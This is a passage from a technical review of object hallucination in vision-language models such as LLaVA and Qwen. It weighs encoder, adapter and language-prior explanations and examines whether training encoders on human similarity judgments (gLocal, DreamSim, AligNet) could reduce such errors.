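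The image representations were identical under both scores, so they held information that the whole-sentence comparison had missed. But the new score was still wrong for more than a third of the COCO images, while CLIP models trained on the task reached 84% accuracy or more. Part of that improvement may come from CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA does not use. This could explain why an encoder can become much better at rejecting false captions without making the whole model hallucinate less. Oh and Hwang cite one test from the earlier work in which POPE accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.2% after researchers connected a CLIP trained in this way to a VLM.

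Oh and Hwang's test on a VLM adds little. They used their score to filter the training data for LLaVA's adapter, and POPE accuracy rose from 50.6% to 55.5% at the best filtering level. But guessing scores 50%, accuracy at the other filtering levels stayed below 52%, and Oh and Hwang skipped LLaVA's second training stage.

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) took POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested whether its image encoder, CLIP, could detect the objects in question. They judged whether an object was present by measuring the similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and of a phrase such as "A photo of a dog". This was correct in 83% of cases. Ren and colleagues conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that the language model is the main cause of the hallucinations.

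Their other figures weaken this conclusion. The precision of 83.7%, recall of 98.3% and accuracy of 83.0% imply that the object was present in about 82% of these failures, so always answering "present" would have been almost as accurate. For the objects that LLaVA had hallucinated, the encoder-based judgment was right only about 15% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that CLIP detects objects that LLaVA misses, but almost no evidence that CLIP rules out objects that LLaVA hallucinates. A stricter similarity threshold might change that.

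Other researchers use probes, small predictors trained on a model's internal numbers to see whether a fact can be read from them. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a probe experiment on six VLMs, using images that could usually be altered without changing the model's answer. Probes on each model's encoder could tell altered images from originals, and their accuracy was 0.66 to 0.71 higher than the rate at which answers changed. This gap somewhat overstates the unused information, because guessing would give a probe an accuracy of about 0.5 if half the images were altered, and because detecting a change is easier than identifying it. A failed probe is also inconclusive. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* points out that averaging the patches before probing may lose details that the separate patches still hold.

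### The link between vision and language

Some visual information gets lost after the vision encoder. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined three VLMs that misread the positions of points in charts. Probes recovered every position correctly from the vision encoders, but they were less accurate on every layer of the language models.

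The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives a reason to expect this link to improve by itself. It holds that capable models of different kinds converge on similar representations because they all learn about the same world. If vision and language models arranged concepts in the same way, an adapter would need to do little more than rotate one arrangement to match the other.

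So far, separately trained vision and language models have converged only partly. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) measured their alignment using 1,024 images and their captions. For each image, the researchers took the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then calculated how much the two lists overlapped. Lists chosen at random would overlap by about 1%. With informative captions, the overlap between vision and language models was more than 30%, compared with about 50% between two vision models or two language models. Language models that did better on a broad test of knowledge were also better aligned with vision models, with a correlation of 0.66 on long, detailed captions written by people. On short machine-written captions, the correlation was 0.26, too weak to distinguish from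 chance with this number of models.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that full convergence will never happen, because images and captions contain different information. In one of their examples, a vision model gives two city photographs a similarity of 0.96, but their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about an old building at night, have a similarity of 0.44. In another, two captions about a small bird on a branch have a similarity of 0.97, but the photographs look so different that their similarity is −0.06.

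Such differences rule out a simple translation. Imagine two maps of the same three towns. If the towns are the same distances apart on both, one map can be turned or flipped until it lies exactly on top of the other. If one pair of towns is close together on the first map and far apart on the second, no amount of turning or flipping will help, since neither changes any distance. The same holds for representations. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the vision model's lists for two concepts and $w_A$ and $w_B$ the language model's. A linear map $T$ that preserves distances also preserves the dot products from which cosine similarity comes, so if it carried every $v$ to its $w$, then

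$$v_A \cdot v_B = T(v_A) \cdot T(v_B) = w_A \cdot w_B$$

for every pair of concepts. A single pair with different similarities is enough to make such a map impossible. Across COCO, the typical disagreement between a vision model and a text model was about three times that between two text models.

Adapters can stretch distances, so this result alone does not show that they fail. Gideoni and colleagues therefore also consider all linear maps. A linear map preserves analogies. If the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen" in one space, the two steps are also equal in the other. Gideoni and colleagues collected photographs for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies. Text models placed the right concept among their ten best answers more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%, so no linear map can carry every concept across exactly. But an approximate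 map is often good enough for a VLM, and many adapters are not linear. They reply that no adapter can restore missing information, such as the exact shade when the word is only "green". Losing the shade does no harm in a model that goes from image to text. The problem is serious only when the language model needs a distinction that the visual representation lacks.

Their most direct experiment tests whether a VLM can connect an object in an image with its name without having been trained on the two together. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with an encoder that had learned only to classify images. For each of three models, they removed images and texts about a different five of 15 concepts, such as zebras, pizza and umbrellas, from the paired training data. The encoder could classify these objects, and the language model could answer questions like "What is a zebra?", but the finished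 VLMs named the missing concepts in only 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% for a model trained on the full data.

Some of the failures were plain hallucinations, such as describing a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe" or a woman's umbrella as a kite. Detection was 1.2% in much smaller models, and more powerful adapters raised it only to about 2%. Part of the larger model's 21.5% may come from training examples the filter missed, because stricter filtering roughly halved the rate.

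In this experiment the link is clearly at fault, but the setup is artificial, because LLaVA's usual encoder, CLIP, learned from captions, and ordinary training data contain plenty of zebras. The result is most relevant to objects that seldom appear in paired data. It cannot explain why a model that has seen thousands of labeled benches reports a bench that isn't there.

To look at more ordinary failures, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models with different encoders of the same design. Encoders that were better aligned with the language model generally gave better results on four tests of known weaknesses, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken or telling apart images that CLIP finds similar. The correlation was close to zero on two tests of visual reasoning, which makes it less likely that the aligned encoders were simply better at everything. However, encoders trained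 with captions could be both better aligned and better suited to the first four tests. The researchers did not test the models on POPE or CHAIR, and they say they have not shown that repairing the misalignment reduces failures. Their measure of alignment also uses no human judgments, so an encoder that groups images more as people do is not necessarily better aligned with a language model.

### Language priors and visual tokens that resemble text

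The language prior is easiest to see when it contradicts the picture. When Ren and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5-13B a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, it said there were seven, the same answer it gave without the picture. On POPE, the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B's probabilities were closer to its text-only probabilities when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This could mean that the prior overpowered the visual evidence, but it could also mean that the visual evidence was weak and the model had only the prior to rely on.

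*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities. When a model called a blue banana yellow, its internal state encoded "blue" almost as strongly as when it answered correctly. Across 3,451 model-image pairs, the strength of the visual encoding predicted whether the answer was correct barely better than chance. In these conflicts between image and expectation, the models encoded the visual evidence but answered according to their prior expectations.

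*FADE* (2026) traces the prior to particular layers. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token separately. Even when the final answer was wrong, attention pushed toward the correct one, but the feed-forward steps in layers 16 to 22 then pushed away from it. The comparison included only 10 wrong answers, so it is suggestive at best. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers a stronger test. The researchers located components that contribute to hallucination in five models and suppressed them. This reduced object hallucination by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

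Language can also affect the visual tokens. The language model has to compare visual tokens with words, so training moves the two closer together. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Language Overwrites Vision* that training moves them too close. In a large sample of captions, they found the directions in which the captions' representations vary most, known as principal components. The leading directions were nearly the same for different collections of text, so they seem to reflect general habits of language more than any particular subject. The visual tokens also lay largely along these directions.

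A small example shows why this could hide visual detail. Suppose two image patches have the vectors (6, 2) and (6, −1), where the first number is the component along the main text direction. Their cosine similarity is 0.88, because the large first number they share outweighs the difference in the second. If the first number is set to zero, the vectors become (0, 2) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

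Saini and colleagues remove the shared part in the same way. If $v$ is a visual token, $m$ the average of the text representations and $u_1, \ldots, u_k$ the leading text directions, the corrected token is

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big((v - m) \cdot u_i\big)\, u_i$$

The dot product measures how far the token extends along each text direction, and the formula subtracts that amount. The model needs no new training. After this correction, probes identified the objects in an image more accurately at every depth of the language model. Saini and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the language model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which words score highest there. Patches of one image gave words like "a" before the correction and "bench", "doorway" and "open" after it.

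| Model | POPE accuracy | CHAIR per object | CHAIR per caption | Present objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.8% | 15.8% | 52.8% | 77.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, corrected | 83.8% | 13.0% | 45.6% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.3% | 10.4% | 35.2% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, corrected | 88.4% | 8.2% | 29.8% | 67.5% |

POPE accuracy rose by only about one point for each model. Hallucinations per object in captions fell more, by 18% for LLaVA and 21% for Qwen. LLaVA's captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present, so some of its improvement may come from saying less. Qwen's captions did not, so its result is more convincing. A separate test used photographs of dining tables without the objects that often appear with them, such as cups and bottles. The correction reduced false reports of these objects by more than half on average.

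Gideoni and colleagues find better alignment helpful and Saini and colleagues find too much of it harmful, but they measure different things. Gideoni and colleagues compare relations, such as whether a cat is close to a dog in both models. Saini and colleagues measure how far all visual tokens lean in the directions typical of text. If every token leans the same way, the tokens look more like text, but cats come no closer to dogs. A good link would preserve the relations without making all the tokens lean toward text.

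### How much each part can account for

Only one of these experiments directly estimates how often the necessary visual evidence was missing. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the model's visual tokens encoded both the object and its correct attribute. If a traffic light was red, for example, they used the logit lens to see whether "red" ranked above other colors in the patches that showed the light. A probe combined the rankings from all layers into a yes-or-no answer. In these models the visual tokens come before the question, so they can't contain anything the model inferred from it.

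The evidence was there in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. A probe can be wrong, so the researchers also calculated a cautious lower limit. They added noise to the object to see how often the probe stopped finding evidence when there was less to find:

$$\text{share with unused evidence} \geq 1 - \frac{\text{errors without detected evidence, original image}}{\text{errors without detected evidence, noisy image}}$$

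This gives at least 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. If the assumptions hold, missing evidence accounts for at most 22.5% of LLaVA's errors on these questions and 39.0% of Qwen's.

Better vision could exceed that limit, because clearer evidence may be easier to use. When Veikherman and colleagues blurred everything around the object, LLaVA's error rate fell from 39.2% to 36.6%. Making the language model attend more to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors in which the probe had found evidence remained uncorrected.

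The visual evidence may also have been ambiguous. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) used the same collection of photographs to study false claims about attributes, such as calling a denim jacket leather. Across 10,791 cases in which the attribute was absent, the visual signal predicted false claims much better than the language prior did. Both findings can be true, because a jacket's representation may contain enough evidence of denim for a probe to detect and also enough evidence of leather to mislead the model.

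Zhang (2026) made a similar estimate for objects rather than attributes in *Encoded but Disconnected*, applying the logit lens to POPE errors in three VLMs. The correct answer was present in the middle layers in 68–91% of cases, but this figure depends heavily on the kind of error. When a model wrongly answered "no", the middle layers favored "yes" 95–100% of the time, whereas when it wrongly answered "yes", they favored "no" less than 5% of the time. The middle layers may simply lean toward "yes". As with the encoder test by Ren and colleagues, the hidden knowledge concerns objects that the model missed rather than objects that it hallucinated.

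Zhang also tested whether the signal in the middle layers controls the answer by copying internal states from correctly answered questions into failed ones. This almost never corrected an error. However, the test was unlikely to succeed because the questions were yes-or-no and each copied state came from a question with the opposite correct answer, which was the wrong answer the model had already given. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, copying the state of the last token also failed, but copying the states of the whole sequence worked, which suggests that the visual evidence is spread over many tokens.

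The task matters as much as the kind of error. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's word choices with and without visual input as it wrote. The model relied less on the image as the text grew longer, and hallucinations came in clusters. This helps explain why fixes to vision and fixes to language do well on different tests. The stronger encoder removed 14% of LLaVA's POPE errors, while removing the text directions eliminated only about 6% of LLaVA's and 9% of Qwen's. Removing the text directions worked better on captions, where it lowered the per-object hallucination rate by about 20%, compared with about 4% for contrastive fine-tuning.

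The division is not strict. In *Not Blind but Silenced*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) paste an out-of-place object into the background of an image, such as a car on a soccer field. They penalize words whose probabilities hardly change, since those words probably come from the prior, and strengthen visual features that stay stable. For LLaVA-1.5, this lowered the per-object rate from 14.1% to 9.6% and raised POPE accuracy in the adversarial setting from 80.1% to 84.7%.

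These results suggest that the main source of hallucinations depends on the type of error. On questions about attributes, roughly 60–85% of errors occur because the model fails to use visual evidence, and the rest occur because the evidence is missing. In long captions, the language side probably causes the largest share, since suppressing a few components removed up to 76% of object hallucinations. Faulty vision seems to explain more of the objects invented in short answers than the slogan "encoded but unused" implies, but the only measured gain from replacing the encoder is 14%, and part of that may come from the adapter. The share caused by the link between the encoder and the language model is unknown, because nobody has repaired the link alone and counted the remaining hallucinations. The shares also overlap, because the same error can sometimes be corrected by either strengthening the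 visual evidence or weakening the prior. A more human-like encoder could therefore also reduce errors in which the evidence was present, but only if it makes that evidence easier for the language model to use.

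## Training vision models on human similarity judgments

Training an encoder on people's judgments of which things are alike can make it more human-like. Researchers at TU Berlin and Google, later joined by colleagues from two Max Planck institutes, have pursued this idea since 2022. Their largest project, AligNet, made several vision models' similarity judgments match people's much more closely and improved the models' classification of unfamiliar images. It did not test whether a VLM with such an encoder hallucinates less.

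### The odd-one-out task

In what psychologists call the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and pick the one that fits least. When the pictures show a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most vision models pick the cat, because the models rely more on superficial features such as background color and texture. Researchers could instead ask people to rate similarity from 0 to 10, but two people may use such a scale differently.

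A vision model can take the test without understanding any instructions. Researchers compute how similar its representations of the three images are, pair by pair. The image left out of the most similar pair is the model's answer. A function called softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities:

$$p(\text{pair } ab) = \frac{e^{s_{ab}}}{e^{s_{ab}} + e^{s_{ac}} + e^{s_{bc}}}$$

Suppose the similarity is 2.0 for the fox and cat, 1.0 for the cat and starfish, and 0.5 for the fox and starfish. (These are dot products, which can be larger than 1.) The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, and dividing each by their sum of 11.76 gives probabilities of about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The fox and cat are the most likely pair, so the starfish is the most likely odd one out, at 63%, followed by the fox at 23% and the cat at 14%.

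The probabilities also show how uncertain the model is. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here the entropy is 1.31 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three equally likely answers. If the similarity of the fox and cat were 5.0 instead of 2.0, the entropy would fall to 0.21 bits.

The main source of human answers is THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. About 12,000 people have given 4.7 million answers about which of three photographs is the odd one out. The choice is easy for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but ambiguous for a knife, a table and a candelabra. To measure agreement, the collectors showed each of 1,000 triplets to 25 people, and estimated that even a perfect predictor would match only about 67% of individual answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

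### Bigger models and the gLocal transform

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that more accurate image classifiers are hardly better at matching people's similarity judgments. Across many models, the correlation between agreement with people on THINGS and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, was only 0.099. A model's size and architecture made essentially no difference. The training data and the training task mattered much more, and models trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied collections, agreed more with people.

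Larger models may even be less human-like for a different kind of similarity. The 2025 study *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* tested how well models match people's judgments of distorted images. Larger models matched those judgments less well, as did models that had seen each training image more often.

The 2022 study also found a partial remedy that takes little computation. The researchers trained a single matrix, like the one in LLaVA's adapter, to transform the representations so that they matched human answers for some of the THINGS images. Agreement then improved for the other THINGS images and for two separate sets of human judgments. The models therefore already contained much of the information behind human judgments, especially for animals and food, but less of it for sports-related and royal objects.

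Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, asked whether such a transformation also makes a model more useful. A naive version, fitted only to match human answers, did serious damage: the nearest neighbor stayed the same for only 12% of ImageNet test photographs. THINGS triplets usually contain three unrelated objects, so the answers contain a lot of information about how animals differ from furniture but almost none about how one dog breed differs from another.

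Their solution, gLocal, adds a penalty for disturbing local neighborhoods. It looks for the transformation $W$ that minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda \lVert W - cI \rVert^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}$ is large when the model gives low probability to the answers people chose. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}$ is large when an image's closest neighbors differ from those in the original space. The last term keeps $W$ close to a plain rescaling, $cI$, where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing and $c$ is a constant. The settings $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ control how much each term counts. With gLocal, 76% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbor. The table shows the results for one large CLIP model, including its average accuracy on new categories after learning from five examples of each.

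| Version of CLIP | Agreement with people on THINGS | Accuracy from five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 67.7% |
| Naive transformation | 60.1% | 47.6% |
| gLocal | 60.1% | 69.9% |

The two transformed versions agree with people equally often, but their accuracy differs by 22 percentage points. This is evidence against Sucholutsky and Griffiths's view that human alignment is often enough for learning well from few examples. The other properties that training preserves matter at least as much as alignment.

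The human answers did matter, though. When the researchers replaced each one with a different answer, gLocal either had no effect or made the model substantially worse. With gLocal, models trained only on ImageNet labels improved at recognizing broad categories but hardly at all on the other tests.

### DreamSim and judgments of how pictures look

THINGS mostly records how people group kinds of objects. Stephanie Fu and colleagues introduced DreamSim in 2023 to measure how alike two pictures look, which also depends on layout, color and perspective. DreamSim uses NIGHTS, a dataset of about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. For each triplet, people judged which of two variations was more like a reference image.

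In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained existing encoders on human similarity judgments and tested them on other tasks. The encoders improved at counting objects, outlining them, estimating depth and finding other pictures of the same object. Sundaram and colleagues report that performance on further tasks, including medical images and frames from 3D environments, was mostly preserved rather than improved. Better counting is relevant to hallucination, but testing how well an encoder counts doesn't test the language model, which may still give the wrong number.

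The benefits may also depend on which objects people judged. *Beginning with You* (2025) used the NIGHTS judgments at the start of training a vision-language encoder rather than at the end. The gains were largest on tests whose objects overlapped with those in NIGHTS. If that holds generally, what models learn from similarity judgments is less general than it would need to be for the shortcut argument to work.

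Training on judgments of how things look can also have different effects from training on judgments of what kind of thing they are. In *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of 200 pictures a person had seen from electrical brain recordings. They trained a network to translate the recordings into an image encoder's representations, then looked for the closest picture. With the encoder DINOv2, the closest picture was the right one 21% of the time, and 42% after DreamSim training. Encoders trained with gLocal did about as well as unaligned ones. Each picture had appeared for only a tenth of a second, and the researchers suggest that the recordings mainly reflect first impressions of shape, orientation and color, which DreamSim's judgments capture better.

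### How AligNet works

AligNet is intended to make a model organize broad categories as people do, without the damage that the naive transformation caused. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025. According to BIFOLD, a machine-learning institute in Berlin, the partners were Google DeepMind, the machine-learning group at TU Berlin, and the Max Planck institutes for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences and for Human Development.

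THINGS has millions of human similarity judgments but few images. A large model trained directly on this data overfits to those images and forgets other skills. In the researchers' tests, direct training nearly always lowered accuracy at recognizing ImageNet categories from one example. So they used the judgments to build a substitute for human judges and used it to label far more images.

To make a teacher model, they first took SigLIP-So400m, a strong encoder that had learned from images and text, kept it fixed and trained a transformation on top of it with the THINGS answers. They trained on probabilities rather than single answers, using a statistical model to estimate from all the answers how people would divide over each triplet. The teacher could therefore learn which triplets have an obvious answer (such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra) and which do not (such as a knife, a table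 and a candelabra). Its agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

Next, to generate new triplets, they ran ImageNet's 1.28 million training images through the teacher and sorted them by program into clusters of similar images. Each triplet contained two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher then gave each of 10 million triplets three probabilities, called soft labels, like the 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 for the fox, cat and starfish. Students trained on random triplets did clearly worse later.

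Finally they trained other models, the students, to reproduce the soft labels. If the teacher's probabilities are $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and the student's are $q_1, q_2, q_3$, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The penalty is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. If the teacher gives the three pairs 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, a student that gives every pair one third has a penalty of 0.19. A student that gives them 0.14, 0.63 and 0.23 confidently picks the wrong image and has a penalty of 0.64. A second penalty keeps the student's trained numbers close to their starting values, to preserve what it has already learned.

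The training changed every layer of the student, most strongly the last ones. Before alignment, one image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar colors, textures or backgrounds, but afterward it placed them close to other animals. In general, pictures of the same kind of thing moved closer together, and pictures from different broad categories, such as an owl and a truck, moved apart.

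### Agreement with people on Levels

The researchers collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people to test the students on new judgments, with five answers for each triplet. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from the same category, and boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. The table gives the share of triplets on which a model picked the same image as most people, before and after AligNet training.

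| Model | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (ImageNet classifier) | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| CapPa (learned to write captions) | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
| DINOv1 (learned from images alone) | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 (the same, with more data) | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| SigLIP (learned from images and text) | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
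| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not aligned | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| Agreement between people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The original ViT-L separated categories as well as people did, but on coarse triplets it was barely better than guessing. A model can therefore learn to tell a thousand categories apart without learning which of them belong together. After training, coarse scores rose from 35–57% to 66–69%. The human score was 62%, which measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the others. Models can exceed that score without being more human-like than people, because a model that has learned the typical answer can match the majority more often than most individuals do.

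*Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, a 2025 press statement from the Max Planck Society, mentions an improvement of up to 93.5% in agreement with people. This figure needs some care because it is the relative change for ViT-L, whose score rose by 33 percentage points from near chance. DINOv2's score rose by 11 points.

The student models' uncertainty also became more human-like. People took a median of 2.0 seconds on boundary triplets and 3.3 seconds on coarse ones, and they were slower on triplets where they disagreed more. Before training, correlations between the models' entropy and people's response times on coarse triplets ranged from −0.01 to 0.18. After training, they were 0.48 to 0.51 in the main paper but closer to 0.4 in the supplement.

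Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading VLMs in 2025, came close to human agreement on coarse triplets without special training. The comparison with the other models is not exact, because Gemini saw the three images in sequence and answered in words, while the researchers read the other models' answers directly from their representations. The result still suggests that ordinary training can give a VLM fairly human similarity judgments.

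Among six vision models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), those that agreed more with people about broad categories also had internal features that people found easier to interpret, though six models are too few to show that this holds generally.

### Gains on other tasks, and where they come from

Muttenthaler and colleagues next tested whether the aligned models were better at ordinary vision tasks. In one-shot classification, where a model learns each category from a single example, alignment improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets and four models. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, DINOv2's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its original level.

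The four BREEDS tests use different subtypes of each category for training and testing. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles. Every model improved on all four tests. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that fool most classifiers, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. The aligned SigLIP model still classified only 37% of these photographs correctly.

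These results are good evidence that AligNet makes models more robust, but whether the human judgments are responsible is less clear. The students also learned from a teacher that was stronger than most of them, and copying a strong model often helps by itself. To separate the two effects, the researchers made a control version, UnAligNet, whose teacher labeled the triplets without its human-trained transformation. UnAligNet kept most of the one-shot improvement. The human judgments added a small benefit that was consistent and statistically significant.

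They mattered much more for agreement with people. The researchers found the 200 pairs of pictures on which AligNet and the control disagreed most, and asked 49 people how similar the contents of each pair were. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 for AligNet and −0.12 for the control, and every participant agreed more with AligNet. The control seemed to put more weight on differences such as color or style.

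On BREEDS, the human judgments may have mattered more. Even SigLIP-So400m, the model behind the teacher, improved when it was trained as a student, and some smaller students outperformed it on one of the four tests. A model trained only on the AligNet triplets also came close to the others on BREEDS and THINGS, but it reached only 27% on one-shot ImageNet classification, against 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. A model learns from the triplets how categories relate, but it still needs ordinary training to recognize what is in a picture.

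The SigLIP results are the most relevant to VLMs, since many use it as their encoder. SigLIP gained less than the weaker models and became slightly worse on blurred or noisy images and on drawings and sculptures. The newer SigLIP2 still benefited on most one-shot and BREEDS tests, but on unusual images the effect was negligible or harmful. The Max Planck Society's claim that the aligned models show no loss in performance is therefore too strong.

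### Similarity depends on context and on the person

AligNet gives each image one fixed representation, so the similarity between two images is always the same. People's similarity judgments depend on context, so they group a mug differently in a cupboard and in a moving box. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) shows that models match human judgments better when they take context into account.

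One triplet contains a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities picks the dog as the odd one out, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. When a picture of a deer served as context, people picked the canoe instead, because the dog and the cart both involve animals.

A small example shows why no fixed arrangement can give both answers. Let the first number measure how much a picture shows a vehicle and the second how much it shows an animal. The canoe is (1, 0), the dog (0, 1) and the cart (0.8, 0.6). The dot product of the cart with the canoe is 0.8, and with the dog 0.6, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight of the second number, the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 1.2 and the canoe becomes the odd one out. Born and colleagues do this for all the dimensions of an encoder's space at once:

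$$s_{ij|c} = x_i^{\top} A_c \, x_j$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ represent the two images, and a small network computes the table of weights $A_c$ from the context image $c$. In the example, $A_c$ leaves the vehicle dimension unchanged and doubles the animal dimension.

They trained and tested this on more than a million triplets derived from an older experiment, in which people saw a picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The central picture became the context. The table shows how often each model matched the human answer with its encoder unchanged, with a fixed transformation trained for this task, and with similarities that could depend on the context.

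| Encoder | Unchanged | Fixed transformation | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Using context improved results by 7 to 10 percentage points over a fixed transformation, including for models already aligned with AligNet. AligNet on its own improved SigLIP by 10 points, but the aligned version led the original by only 0.3 points once both had learned to use context. For the classifier ViT, AligNet's advantage remained large.

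A weakness in the data may affect these figures. People chose the two pictures most like the central one, and the researchers assumed, without asking them, that those two were also the most similar pair in each triplet. The data also contain only one person's answer for each set of pictures, so a model could not learn how much people agree.

In a VLM like LLaVA, the encoder produces the same lists of numbers for an image whatever the user asks, so only the language model can adjust to the purpose of the question. Making the encoder more human-like with a method like AligNet would not change that.

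People also differ in how they judge similarity. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) adapted DreamSim to each of eight people, using that person's own judgments. The correlation with the person's judgments of 100 images rose for all eight, from about 0.25 to 0.31 on average. The differences between people are therefore partly systematic. A model that learns the majority's answers, as AligNet does, loses these differences.

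### Why better classification need not mean fewer invented objects

Neither the AligNet paper nor its supplement tests a VLM for hallucination. The only VLMs they include are two Gemini models, evaluated on the odd-one-out test with their own vision systems. Later work by Born and colleagues measures only odd-one-out accuracy. Sundaram and colleagues come closest with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant examples before it produces an answer. Better examples may lead to better answers, but the study does not count false statements about images. When Lampinen and Greff call aligned models more reliable, they are referring to standard vision tasks such as classification.

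The gains in classification might not lead to fewer hallucinations in VLMs. A classifier only has to name something in the picture, while a VLM describing a desk also has to avoid mentioning a mouse that isn't there. Each THINGS photograph shows one central object, and people compared whole pictures, so their answers contain almost no information about which small objects are missing from a scene.

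AligNet also trains a different part of the encoder's output from the part a VLM usually reads. It compares lists of numbers that each summarize a whole image, while a VLM usually reads a separate list for each patch. The patch lists also change during training, and their average shows the same regrouping of categories, but the average cannot show whether the patch with the mouse has become easier to read.

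The one-shot results may also be less useful to a VLM than they look. They show that an aligned encoder helps a new classifier learn from a single example, but LLaVA's adapter has far more examples of benches and dogs, so a better starting arrangement may make little difference. It could help more with objects that rarely appear in the training data.

Some of the regrouping could even increase hallucinations. In the gLocal experiments, the categories of food and drink moved closer together, as most people would group them. Food and drink also appear together on tables, and VLMs already tend to report cups and bottles on dining tables that have none. Moving the two categories closer could make this error more common. Grouping pictures of the same kind of thing more closely could also make it harder to read off a color or material, which could increase attribute hallucinations. Nobody has measured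 either effect in a VLM.

Object hallucination can also change greatly even when the encoder stays the same. On one version of POPE, Ren and colleagues raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 64.9% to 86.7% only by suppressing the language prior as the model generated its answers. Some of that gain may come from correcting a bias toward answering "yes", which a better encoder might not correct.

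The more human-like uncertainty is perhaps the most promising result for reducing hallucination, since a model could decline to answer when its uncertainty is high. But AligNet's entropy measures uncertainty about which pictures belong together, not about whether an object is present, and an ordinary VLM has no step that passes this measure to the language model.

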